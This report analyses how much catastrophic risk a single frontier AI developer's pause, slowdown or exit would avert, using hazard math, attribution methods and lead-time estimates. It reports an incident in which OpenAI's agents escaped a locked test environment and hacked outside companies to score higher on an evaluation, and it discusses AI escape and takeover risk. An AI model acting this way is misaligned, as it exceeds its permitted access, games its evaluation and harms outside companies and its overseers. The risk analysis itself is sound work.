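# Estimating how much harm one AI developer's restraint would prevent

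## What counts as restraint, and what it means to prevent harm

Restraint is a developer's choice to slow, stop or hold back AI development or releases that it could have carried out. It is unilateral when no agreement binds other developers to do the same. The developers that matter most here are the few that build the most capable AI systems at a given time, known as the frontier. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledge that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

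If one company eased off while most others carried on, the harm prevented would be the difference between the harm expected with its restraint and the harm expected without it. Only one of these two courses of events ever happens, so the difference can't be observed and has to be estimated. The estimate depends heavily on what exactly the company gave up.

### Forms of restraint

The simplest form of restraint is to stop capability training, so that the developer builds nothing stronger than what it already has. According to Axios, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the company was forced to pause its model training by a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Some work would continue even during a complete stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group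 of AI forecasters, describes a pause in which companies use all their computing power (compute) to serve customers. The group expects that companies could still stockpile training data and that their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

A developer that slows down keeps training, but with less compute or weaker tools. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a company would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving about 5% for capability research. Under another, it could use AI models in its own AI research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier. The group wrote both as government rules, though a company could adopt either by itself. The resulting delay is smaller than the cut suggests, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the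 Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of competing developers. In the model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that halves the share of compute it spends on capability research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22.1 months.

A developer can instead train a model and withhold it from the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was still unreleased in April 2026 when the company revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding such a model keeps it from attackers among the public, but it comes too late to avoid any danger from training, and the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

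A developer can also leave the field for good. This is the most thorough form of restraint because it ends all of the developer's future frontier work. It may also help rivals more than any other form, since they may pick up the researchers, chips and customers that the developer releases.

Finally, a developer can offer to pause if others do too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer does not change anyone's training runs until the others act, and by then the restraint is hardly unilateral. The offer is valuable because it makes a common limit on the pace of development, binding every developer at once, more likely. US antitrust law discourages developers from agreeing to such a limit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that competitors who formally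 agree to pause could face automatic condemnation for restricting output. A company that decides alone to pause runs little legal risk, because the relevant statute covers only agreements, but Felstead expects such a pause to accomplish little.

A chip shortage or a failed training run can hold a developer back for as long as any of these, but neither counts as restraint, because the developer didn't choose it.

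### The baseline and averted harm

The baseline is what would have happened if the developer had not held back, and it is easy to get wrong. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate about pausing later that year, reports that most people thought the companies needed more than six months of preparatory work before their next big run anyway. If so, a company that observed the pause would have given up nothing and prevented no harm.

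Averted harm is the expected harm in the baseline minus the expected harm with the restraint, after everyone has reacted. Both terms count harm across the whole world, not just harm from the developer's own products, so a developer's share of the risk is a poor guide to the harm its restraint prevents. Suppose a developer whose systems account for a third of the risk stops. Its customers then turn to other suppliers, some of its researchers change jobs, and its rivals reconsider how fast they need to go. Total risk falls by a third only if these reactions have no net effect on it. If other developers add more risk than the restrained developer removed, averted harm is negative. Anthropic raises this possibility when it warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

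The comparison also has to cover the period after the restraint ends. A review on Astral Codex Ten describes the problem of compute overhang, in which hardware keeps improving during a pause, so companies can jump ahead all at once when it ends instead of moving in steps small enough to test and correct. An estimate that stopped on the last day of the pause would miss this jump. The review discusses a pause across the industry, and it is less clear how large the jump would be if one company paused while its rivals kept training.

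### Harm that adds up, and harm that depends on the first arrival

The break-in of July 2026 is an example of harm that adds up across developers. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Any developer that runs agents of similar strength could have a similar accident, so each one adds to the expected harm. A developer that stops running them removes its own contribution, whether it was ahead of the field or behind it.

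Other harm depends on when any developer first reaches a capability. Once a system can find old flaws in common software, the damage depends largely on how many of those flaws the software's owners have already repaired. Altman had this sort of preparation in mind when he said that developers might have to pace their work so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". A pause by a developer in third place does not change the date when the capability first arrives. A pause by the leading developer delays it, but only by as much as its lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the leader has now.

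A leader that is four months ahead and pauses for twelve therefore postpones the first arrival by four months, if its rival keeps to its old pace. It also removes its own systems' contribution to the additive harm for all twelve months, so the second effect covers three times as many months as the first, even before anyone reacts to the pause. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy that deliberately uses the lead, the "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until dangerous AI is close, then pauses for slightly less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. A single leading company could in theory do this without anyone's agreement. However, the review concedes that the company may not know how close the danger is or how long its lead is.

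Some dangers fit both descriptions. The risk of losing control over a very capable system adds up across developers, because each one's system might escape. It also depends on which developer builds such a system first, if that developer settles what happens afterwards, for good or ill. Which description is used matters a great deal for a developer that trails the leaders. Its exit removes one whole source of danger if the risks add up, but may remove almost nothing if the first developer settles the outcome.

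### Cumulative hazard

Additive harm raises a technical difficulty, because probabilities do not simply add. Two independent dangers of 60% each cannot make 120%. Hazards do add. A hazard is the rate, per month, at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Adding the hazard up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is

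P = 1 − exp(−H).

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of survival over many very short intervals. The chance of surviving each interval is one minus its hazard. The product over the whole period is exp(−H), and P is one minus that product. In Gan's conversion, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, so P is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The result is slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

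When the cumulative hazard H is low, it nearly equals the probability P, but as H increases, P rises more slowly. Doubling H from 0.12 to 0.24 almost doubles P, from 11% to 21%, but doubling it from 1.39 to 2.77 raises P only from 75% to 94%. The same reduction in H therefore lowers P by fewer percentage points when the baseline hazard is already high. If H₀ is the cumulative hazard in the baseline and H₁ is the cumulative hazard with the restraint, the averted probability is exp(−H₁) − exp(−H₀).

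To model several developers, Gan adds up their individual hazards to get the industry's hazard, assuming that a catastrophe at any one of them is a catastrophe for all. The model also distinguishes two sources of danger within each developer. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it stops when training stops. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it continues during a pause.

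Delay therefore has no protective value of its own. In the model, slower development is safer because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of that research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Without it, slowing down only adds months of exposure to systems already running. The 0.36 figure comes from the model's calibration, not from measurement, but because the benefit of delay depends on research, a month of delay isn't necessarily a month of safety. The timing of a pause also matters. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which a developer at full speed crosses in about the last 3 of the 18 months. On that assumption, an early pause removes little danger directly, and most of its benefit has to come from what researchers learn before the developer reaches the upper half.

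### Three equal developers

The whole calculation uses one example, in which three equal developers work at the frontier and each contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.462 over the period. Their hazards add up to 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. Any one of them alone would carry a probability of 37%. The calculation adds hazards because adding the three probabilities would give 111%. In a second version, each developer contributes 0.096, for a total of 0.288 and a probability of 25%. All of these figures are illustrative inputs, not estimates of the real risk.

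The 75% figure and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain its members were. In its scenario, outside assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed, taking a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan adopted both numbers as a scenario and divided the hazard equally among the three developers. The equal division is also a simplification, and Gan makes no claim about how much danger one more real developer would add.

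The 25% comes from Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that combined the judgments of 11 forecasters. It is their estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes before AI of the relevant kind exists. This question is broader than the first because it includes futures in which nobody ever races through those 18 months. Gan therefore treats 25% as a cautious lower case for a model that assumes the race happens.

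Surveys of AI researchers give lower medians. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next round, answered in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey's organisers think researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented. Using the 10% median in the example gives a total hazard of 0.105, or 0.035 for each developer.

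Now let one of the three hold back. To say how much harm this averts, an estimate needs the following quantities:

- The hazard the developer removes from its own work. An exit at the start removes the full 0.462, while a pause of a few weeks removes far less.
- The delay, in months, of the first arrival at a dangerous capability, which the developer's lead limits.
- The displacement share, or the fraction of the restrained activity that reappears at other developers, together with how dangerous the work is once it gets there.
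- The rivals' response: whether the remaining two speed up, slow down or keep their pace once the third has held back.
- The size of the damage, in lives or money or whatever unit the estimate uses, by which to multiply the change in probability.
- The effects through policy, above all any change in the chance that a common rule comes to bind all three.

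## Ways of crediting one developer with averted harm

The simplest way to measure one developer's part in the risk is to remove that developer from the example and keep the other two developers' contributions the same. With all three developers, the cumulative hazard is 1.386 and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. With two, the hazard is 0.924 and the probability is 60.3%. The difference of 14.7 percentage points is the removed developer's but-for effect, which leaves out anything its rivals do in response.

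So a developer that supplies a third of the hazard has a but-for effect of only about a fifth of the risk. If it worked alone, it would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 37.0%. Its systems are just as dangerous when it has rivals, but some of the catastrophes it would cause would then happen without it. In general, the but-for effect of a developer with hazard h, in an industry with total hazard H, is

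exp(−H) × (exp(h) − 1).

In the example exp(−H) is 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.587 gives the 14.7 points.

### But-for effects and Shapley values

Three but-for effects of 14.7 points add up to 44.1 points, which is less than 75 because the developers' risks overlap. Suppose each developer's work has a 37.0% chance of being enough on its own to cause a catastrophe during the period. If these chances are independent, there is a 44% chance that exactly one developer's work would cause a catastrophe, a 26% chance that exactly two developers' work would, and a 5% chance that all three developers' work would. Removing one developer prevents a catastrophe only if that developer was the sole source. In the 31% of cases with two or three sources, a catastrophe happens whichever single developer leaves, so no developer's but-for effect includes these cases.

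But-for effects can also add up to more than the total effect. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who each put $1,000 into a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each has a but-for effect of 15, and the two effects sum to 30.

The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. It is an actor's contribution averaged over every order in which the actors could have joined. In the example, the first developer to start work raises the risk from zero to 37.0%. The next raises it to 60.3%, adding 23.3 points, and the last raises it to 75%, adding 14.7. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and each developer comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of 37.0, 23.3 and 14.7, which is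 25 points. (Gan also averages over orders, using two orders of removal.)

Shapley values always sum to the total because the developers' additions in any one order sum to 75 points, so their averages across all orders do too. The but-for calculation instead treats every developer as though it had arrived last. Dividing the overlapping cases gives the same 25 points as the Shapley calculation. Each developer is credited with all of the risk that it alone creates (14.7 points), half of the risk it shares with just one rival (8.6) and a third of the risk it shares with both (1.7).

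The Shapley value is the only measure that has all the properties Sempere lists. Its values sum to the total, equal actors get equal values, an actor that never changes anything gets zero, and the values from two separate steps add up to the value for both steps together.

The choice of method matters more when the total risk is larger. In the version of the example with a 25% total risk, the but-for effect is 7.5 percentage points and the Shapley value is 8.3. With the survey median of 10%, they are 3.2 and 3.3. Small independent dangers rarely coincide, so there is little overlap to divide among developers.

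### When any one developer would be enough

But the dangers may not be independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that no method the three developers know can control AI above a certain strength, and a 25% chance that such AI is harmless no matter who builds it. Any one developer that builds it then creates the full 75% risk. If all three build it, the risk would still be 75% without any one of them, so each developer's but-for effect is zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that there are more causes than the outcome needs.

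In Sempere's AI example, ten people each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units. The damage would have been the same without any one of them, so each person's but-for effect is zero, while each person's Shapley value is a loss of 1 million units.

A catastrophe could also require all three developers, for instance if only the interaction of all their systems could cause it. Removing any one developer would then remove the whole risk. The table compares the three cases, each with a total risk of 75%. Its figures are percentage points per developer.

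| Source of the danger | Working alone | But-for effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer adds an independent hazard | 37.0 | 14.7 | 25 |
| Any one developer is enough | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| The catastrophe requires all three | 0 | 75 | 25 |

The Shapley value is 25 in every row because three equal developers always get equal shares of the same total. But the harm that one developer's exit would avert, before others react, ranges from none to the entire risk. An estimate of averted harm therefore depends on how far the developers' dangers share a cause, which the Shapley value does not reflect.

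The zeros in the middle row trouble many people because they seem to excuse everyone. Parfit (1984) discusses this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither shooter harms the victim, in the sense of making him worse off given what the other does, but he denies that this clears them. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself. He defines the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which keeps bystanders out of it.

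This rule gives a clear answer when any one of the three developers is enough to cause the catastrophe. The smallest group that could have prevented it is all three, so they cause it together, and none is excused because the others would have caused it anyway. The rule works less well if the catastrophe takes two of the three developers. Stopping any of the three possible pairs would then have prevented it, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit admits the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a rescue platform that needs only four.

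Parfit's principle is about whether an act is wrong, and it does not turn a but-for effect of zero into a positive number. He also holds that people have a duty to join others in doing good only if they believe that enough of the others will act. When any one of the three developers is enough to cause the catastrophe, restraint prevents it only if all three stop, so a developer that is sure its rivals will carry on does not meet Parfit's condition. Whether it is then morally permitted to carry on too is disputed. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) would condemn both the worse developer and the one racing to beat it.

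*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, defines an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote was decisive, so N is zero and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews this measure and compares the definition of causality behind it with the NESS test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result.

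When any one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, the other two would have to stop before the third became decisive. N is therefore 2, and each developer's responsibility is 1/3, the same as its Shapley share. The two measures don't always agree. If the catastrophe requires all three developers, each has a responsibility of 1, for a total of 3. If it requires any two, each has a responsibility of 1/2. The degree of responsibility measures how close a developer came to being decisive, so the values need not sum to 1.

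The example with independent hazards involves chance, which Chockler and Halpern handle with the degree of blame, roughly the responsibility an actor should expect to bear given what it knows. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the independent-hazards example, a developer would bear full responsibility if it alone caused the catastrophe, a half if one rival's work would also have done so, and a third if both rivals' work would have. Multiplying each share by its probability and adding the results gives 25 points, the same as the Shapley value.

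That result assumes that overlapping catastrophes count equally no matter which comes first. Chockler and Halpern would distinguish them. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise, but Suzy's throw is the only cause. Her throw has a responsibility of 1/2, and Billy's has zero. If only the developer whose catastrophe comes first bears responsibility, and each is equally likely to be first, each developer's degree of blame falls to 19.6 points. The sum is then 58.7 points, so part of the catastrophe is not attributed to any developer.

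People's judgments of responsibility seem to follow Chockler and Halpern's model more closely than the but-for test. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked participants how responsible individual members were for the result. The model predicted their answers better than a simple counterfactual model did. This supports using it to predict how the public will divide blame among developers, but it doesn't show that a developer's exit would avert a corresponding share of the harm. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definition.

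### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Writers on career choice developed the best-known argument for discounting an individual's effect. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Such jobs attract many applicants, and if she had turned hers down, a slightly less efficient applicant would have taken it and saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes others worse off only if she causes more carbon emissions than whoever would have had the job instead.

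When applied to AI, the argument conflates two claims that enter the estimate at different points. The first is that the rivals' existing work is already dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe. This explains why the developer's effect is 14.7 points and not 37.0, even if the rivals don't respond to its exit. The second is that rivals will do additional work to fill the gap, which reduces the 14.7 points further. If rivals replaced nine tenths of the lost hazard, as MacAskill's second charity worker replaces nine tenths of the lives saved, the exit would avert only 1.2 points.

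The replacement can also be worse than the original. If the two remaining developers took over all of the third's work and ran it with 20% more hazard, the total risk would rise to 77.2%, and averted harm would be minus 2.2 points. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them, knowing that a more zealous person will take it if he refuses. MacAskill gives the real case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than his replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals can make a similar argument for staying at the frontier, but the argument depends on its actually being safer.

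Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse the job, because taking it would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this for George, but replies that many people have no such commitment against the careers he has in mind, or have one based on a mistake about what would help. He also excludes plainly reprehensible work, such as contract killing, so even the argument's leading defender doesn't think replaceability makes every job acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejects the argument outright as an excuse for building something that might kill everyone.

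Another objection concerns the size of the harm. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, cites a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who said that to undo the damage they had caused, everyone in the mortgage securitization industry would have to give charity "more than they have ever made." Allen's claim is about the whole industry, while MacAskill's argument is about one extra employee. Both could be right, because an industry can do enormous damage even if no single employee makes much difference, just as three developers can produce a 75% risk that none of them can reduce alone.

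The most damaging criticism for an estimate concerns the chain of replacements. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that the person who takes a vacant job leaves or forgoes another one, which somebody else then fills. The effect of the original decision is the sum of the changes along this chain. If a rival hires the researchers of a developer that has stopped, it may hire fewer people from elsewhere. If it buys the developer's chips, it may postpone an order that another buyer then receives. An estimate that looks only at the rival's new staff and chips would overstate how much of the developer's work the rival had replaced.

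The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped to popularise replaceability, the argument that someone else will do the work anyway, but later told readers to rely on it less. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises that anyone who uses the argument to claim that an action has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis to be confident, like the one the organisation had carried out for doctors. 80,000 Hours still considers the idea a useful reminder that the good a person does directly can differ from the difference they make. The claim that someone else will do the work therefore needs evidence about how much of it would reappear elsewhere and how dangerous it would be there.

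### Correlated choice

So far we have assumed that rivals decide independently of the restrained developer, except when they react to its decision. But the leaders of frontier companies read much of the same research and face similar pressures. If they reason alike, their choices are correlated, and a developer that decides to stop learns something about what the others are likely to decide, even if they never hear of its decision.

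The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same computer program. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Neither copy can influence the other, but if one cooperates, the other certainly does too, because it runs the same code on the same inputs.

Theorists disagree about what follows from this. Causal decision theorists count only what a choice causes. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so they recommend defecting. Evidential decision theorists evaluate a choice by what one should expect given that one makes it, and they recommend cooperating. A third group holds that when two agents run the same reasoning, choosing settles its result for both, so the other's matching choice counts even though no signal passes between them.

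The disagreement could change the estimate considerably. Suppose neither rival would stop if the developer carried on, but the developer's decision to stop indicates a 10% chance that both rivals are also stopping, for their own reasons. The expected risk given that it stops is then 0.9 × 60.3%, or 54.3%. An evidential theorist could count 20.7 points of averted harm, while a causal theorist would count 14.7. If all three developers were certain to decide alike, the evidential figure would be the full 75 points. The 10% is invented, like the other inputs, and would be hard to measure because the developers differ in their leaders, investors and beliefs about the danger.

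Developers' decisions can also be correlated because they share information rather than reasoning. If all three developers receive the same alarming test result and stop, each decision is evidence about the others, but the test result explains all three. A causal theorist would put the rivals' restraint in the baseline, since it would have occurred anyway. An outside forecaster who learns that one developer has stopped should still lower the estimate of total risk by more than 14.7 points, because the others are then more likely to stop too. The forecaster can do this without deciding how much of the reduction to credit to that developer.

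It seems best to calculate the causal figure first and report any allowance for correlated choice separately, so that readers who reject the allowance can subtract it. But if a rival pauses because it saw the developer pause, the developer has influenced the rival, and everyone in the dispute agrees that this effect belongs in the estimate.

### Deciding and sharing credit

A developer deciding whether to stop needs to know how the world would differ if it did. Parfit shows why a share of the total benefit is a bad guide to this. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can lift them out by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed. If all five go to the mine and divide the credit equally, each gets credit for twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the first four would have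 saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins them, the ten others die and no more miners are saved.

Parfit is criticising equal shares here, and for five interchangeable rescuers at the mine the equal share is also the Shapley value. His first repair is to subtract from a person's share whatever their joining takes away from the shares of others, which turns the Shapley value into the but-for effect. The fifth rescuer's share falls from twenty lives to zero, because the other four would each have had twenty-five without the fifth. In the three-developer example, if one developer leaves, the Shapley value of each of the other two rises from 25 points to 30.2. Together they gain 10.3 points, so the first developer's corrected share is 25 minus 10.3, or 14.7 points.

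In another of Parfit's cases, saving a hundred people requires all four of the available rescuers. Dividing the credit equally gives each rescuer twenty-five lives, but anyone who left to save fifty people elsewhere would cause a hundred deaths. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others. He accepts that these claims add up to 400 lives, and the total is irrelevant to someone deciding what to do.

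Sempere disagrees and recommends deciding by Shapley values. In his central example, twenty people can either work on a joint project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or each complete a project of their own worth 10. Each person's but-for effect in the joint project is 100, so people who compare but-for effects will all choose it and produce 100 units in total. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, an equal share of the 100, so people who compare Shapley values will choose the separate projects and produce 200.

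The example shows that twenty people can get stuck in a bad arrangement, but not that any one of them should leave on their own. If nineteen have committed to the joint project, the twentieth gains 10 units by leaving but destroys 100. The better outcome requires all of them to leave together. In such cases, Parfit also asks whether the person belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade the group to do it. A developer would likewise calculate the effect of stopping alone and, separately, its chance of bringing about a rule that binds everyone.

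Shapley values also depend on who counts as an actor, which is a practical problem when basing decisions on them. Sempere works through an example in which an Indian state provides vaccines and a charity sends reminders. The charity's value is 250,000 vaccinations if the state counts as one actor, and about 45,000 if the state counts as ten indispensable agencies. The same thing happens if the three developers depend on a single chip supplier, without which none could train anything. Counting the supplier as a fourth actor gives it 43.1 points and cuts each developer's value from 25 to 10.6, but one developer's exit still averts 14.7 points.

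A small but-for effect isn't a reason to ignore a decision either. Parfit points out that a one-in-a-million chance matters a great deal to a nuclear engineer if a million people could die. A minor developer that contributed only 0.01 to the total hazard of 1.386 would have a but-for effect of about a quarter of a percentage point, which still matters when the outcome is a worldwide catastrophe.

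Shapley values are more useful once several developers have acted and someone has to divide the credit or blame, for example when a fund rewards restraint or a regulator allocates liability. Suppose all three developers stop, one at a time. The first to stop reduces the risk by 14.7 points, the second by 23.3 and the third by 37.0, because stopping reduces risk more when fewer other dangers remain. Crediting each developer with the reduction when it stopped would reward the last most and encourage everyone to wait. Crediting each with its but-for effect, given that the other two have stopped, would total 111 points of credit for a 75-point reduction. The Shapley value credits each developer with 25 points, whatever order they stop in.

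In the example, the relevant figure for the decision is 14.7 points, adjusted up or down for any effect of the other developers' and governments' responses.

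## How soon and how fully other developers replace the restrained work

Suppose that, without any restraint, the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability in month T and its nearest rival would reach it L months later. L is the leader's lead. If the leader pauses for P months before it gets there and then resumes where it stopped, it arrives in month T + P. The rival still arrives in month T + L. The capability first exists at the earlier of these two dates, so the pause delays it by

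min(P, L).

A pause by any developer other than the leader does not delay the first arrival, because the leader still arrives in month T. The rule assumes that all developers move at the same speed and that none of them reacts to the pause.

In a hypothetical case, three developers would reach a capability in months 18, 21 and 25. If the leader pauses for two months, the capability first appears in month 20, a delay of two months. If the leader pauses for twelve months, the second developer gets there first, in month 21, so the delay is only three months. The other nine months of the pause only leave the former leader nine months behind the second developer. A twelve-month pause by the second developer alone causes no delay. If both pause for twelve months, the third developer arrives first, in month 25, and the delay is seven months, which is four more than if only the leader had paused.

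If the three equal developers with a combined risk of 75% are also equally capable, L is zero and a pause by any one of them, however long, does not delay the first arrival. Each can then avert harm only by removing its own hazard.

Uncertainty about a developer's lead reduces the delay it should expect from a pause. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be one month or seven, an average of four. A four-month pause would then delay the first arrival by either one month or four, an average of two and a half, whereas it would cause a four-month delay if the lead were known to be four months. The average falls because any lead beyond the length of the pause adds no further delay to offset the cases where the lead is short.

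### How long the leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so dividing a gap in points by 14 gives a rough lead in years.

In early August 2026 Anthropic's best model on the index, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, and OpenAI's best, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. The gap of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress. The Chinese developer Moonshot was 4.4 months behind the top, and Google DeepMind was nearly seven. Epoch also gives a growth rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, and using it barely changes these leads. A bigger problem is that each of the two top scores has a 90% confidence interval about six points wide, or about five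 months of progress, so the index doesn't show which of the two companies was ahead.

Dividing the gap by the growth rate can also mislead because developers advance in jumps. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it scored 5.8 points more than Anthropic's best released model, which implied a lead of five months, but Claude Fable 5 overtook it 47 days later.

A more direct method is to look up how long another developer took to match each top model. Ten OpenAI models took the highest score between September 2024 and April 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, another developer released a model at least as good after a median of about three and a half months. The times ranged from six weeks to seven months.

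The top model on the index changes more often than the developer in first place. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the top position has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI often replaced its own model, however. Epoch's list of top models contains only five changes of developer between September 2024 and June 2026, and OpenAI held first place for all but 39 days of that period. The seven-week median is therefore a poor guide to how soon a paused company would lose its lead to a rival. Leads still go out of date quickly. On a separate index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

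Open-weight models matter when a developer trains a model and withholds it, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run them without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching, the lag rises to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the growth rate gives a lag of nearly seven months.

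Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Withholding a model might therefore keep its capabilities from the general public for about four to seven months, or less if a rival company sells a similar model first.

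### Unreleased models

All these measurements date a capability from the model's release, but its developer has it earlier. The leader's true lead is its lead in release dates plus however much longer it holds a finished model before release than the rival does. If the leader tests for six months and the rival for two, the leader's true lead is four months longer than the gap in release dates. If the rival holds its models longer, the true lead is shorter, and the rival may already be level or ahead.

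A withheld model probably contributed to the sudden change in spring 2026. While GPT-5.5 Pro appeared to be five months ahead, Anthropic already had Claude Mythos but was withholding it. Developers also restrict access to some models they release. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

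An estimate may therefore need two leads. The lead in finished models, including unreleased ones, determines how long a pause postpones accidents in training and internal use, while the lead in releases determines how long it postpones misuse by the public. A general index can also miss the capability that matters. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall but be very capable in its domain, and Epoch scores cybersecurity separately.

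### Ideas that spread from the leader

Rivals learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees, so they have less to learn when the leader pauses, and they slow down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with one leader and one follower. Each month the follower advances by an amount *a* through its own research and closes a fraction δ of the remaining capability gap by picking up the leader's ideas, a process Gan calls diffusion.

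Once the leader halts, a gap of G shrinks at the rate a + δG. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, until only the follower's own research remains. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares progress from diffusion with progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was previously keeping pace, it was moving at a + δG₀, so the lead was L = G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing one time by the other gives

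T* / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, and the follower catches up in a time equal to the lead. If diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, the ratio is about 2, and the follower takes about twelve months to close a six-month lead.

Gan chose a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time to match the AI Futures Project's judgments of four to eight months and roughly twelve months. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, these inputs imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share, and it is sensitive to the assumed lead. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

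The more research a follower can do itself, the less a leader gains when outside ideas become scarce. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies the pace of the follower's own research, expressed here as a fraction of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

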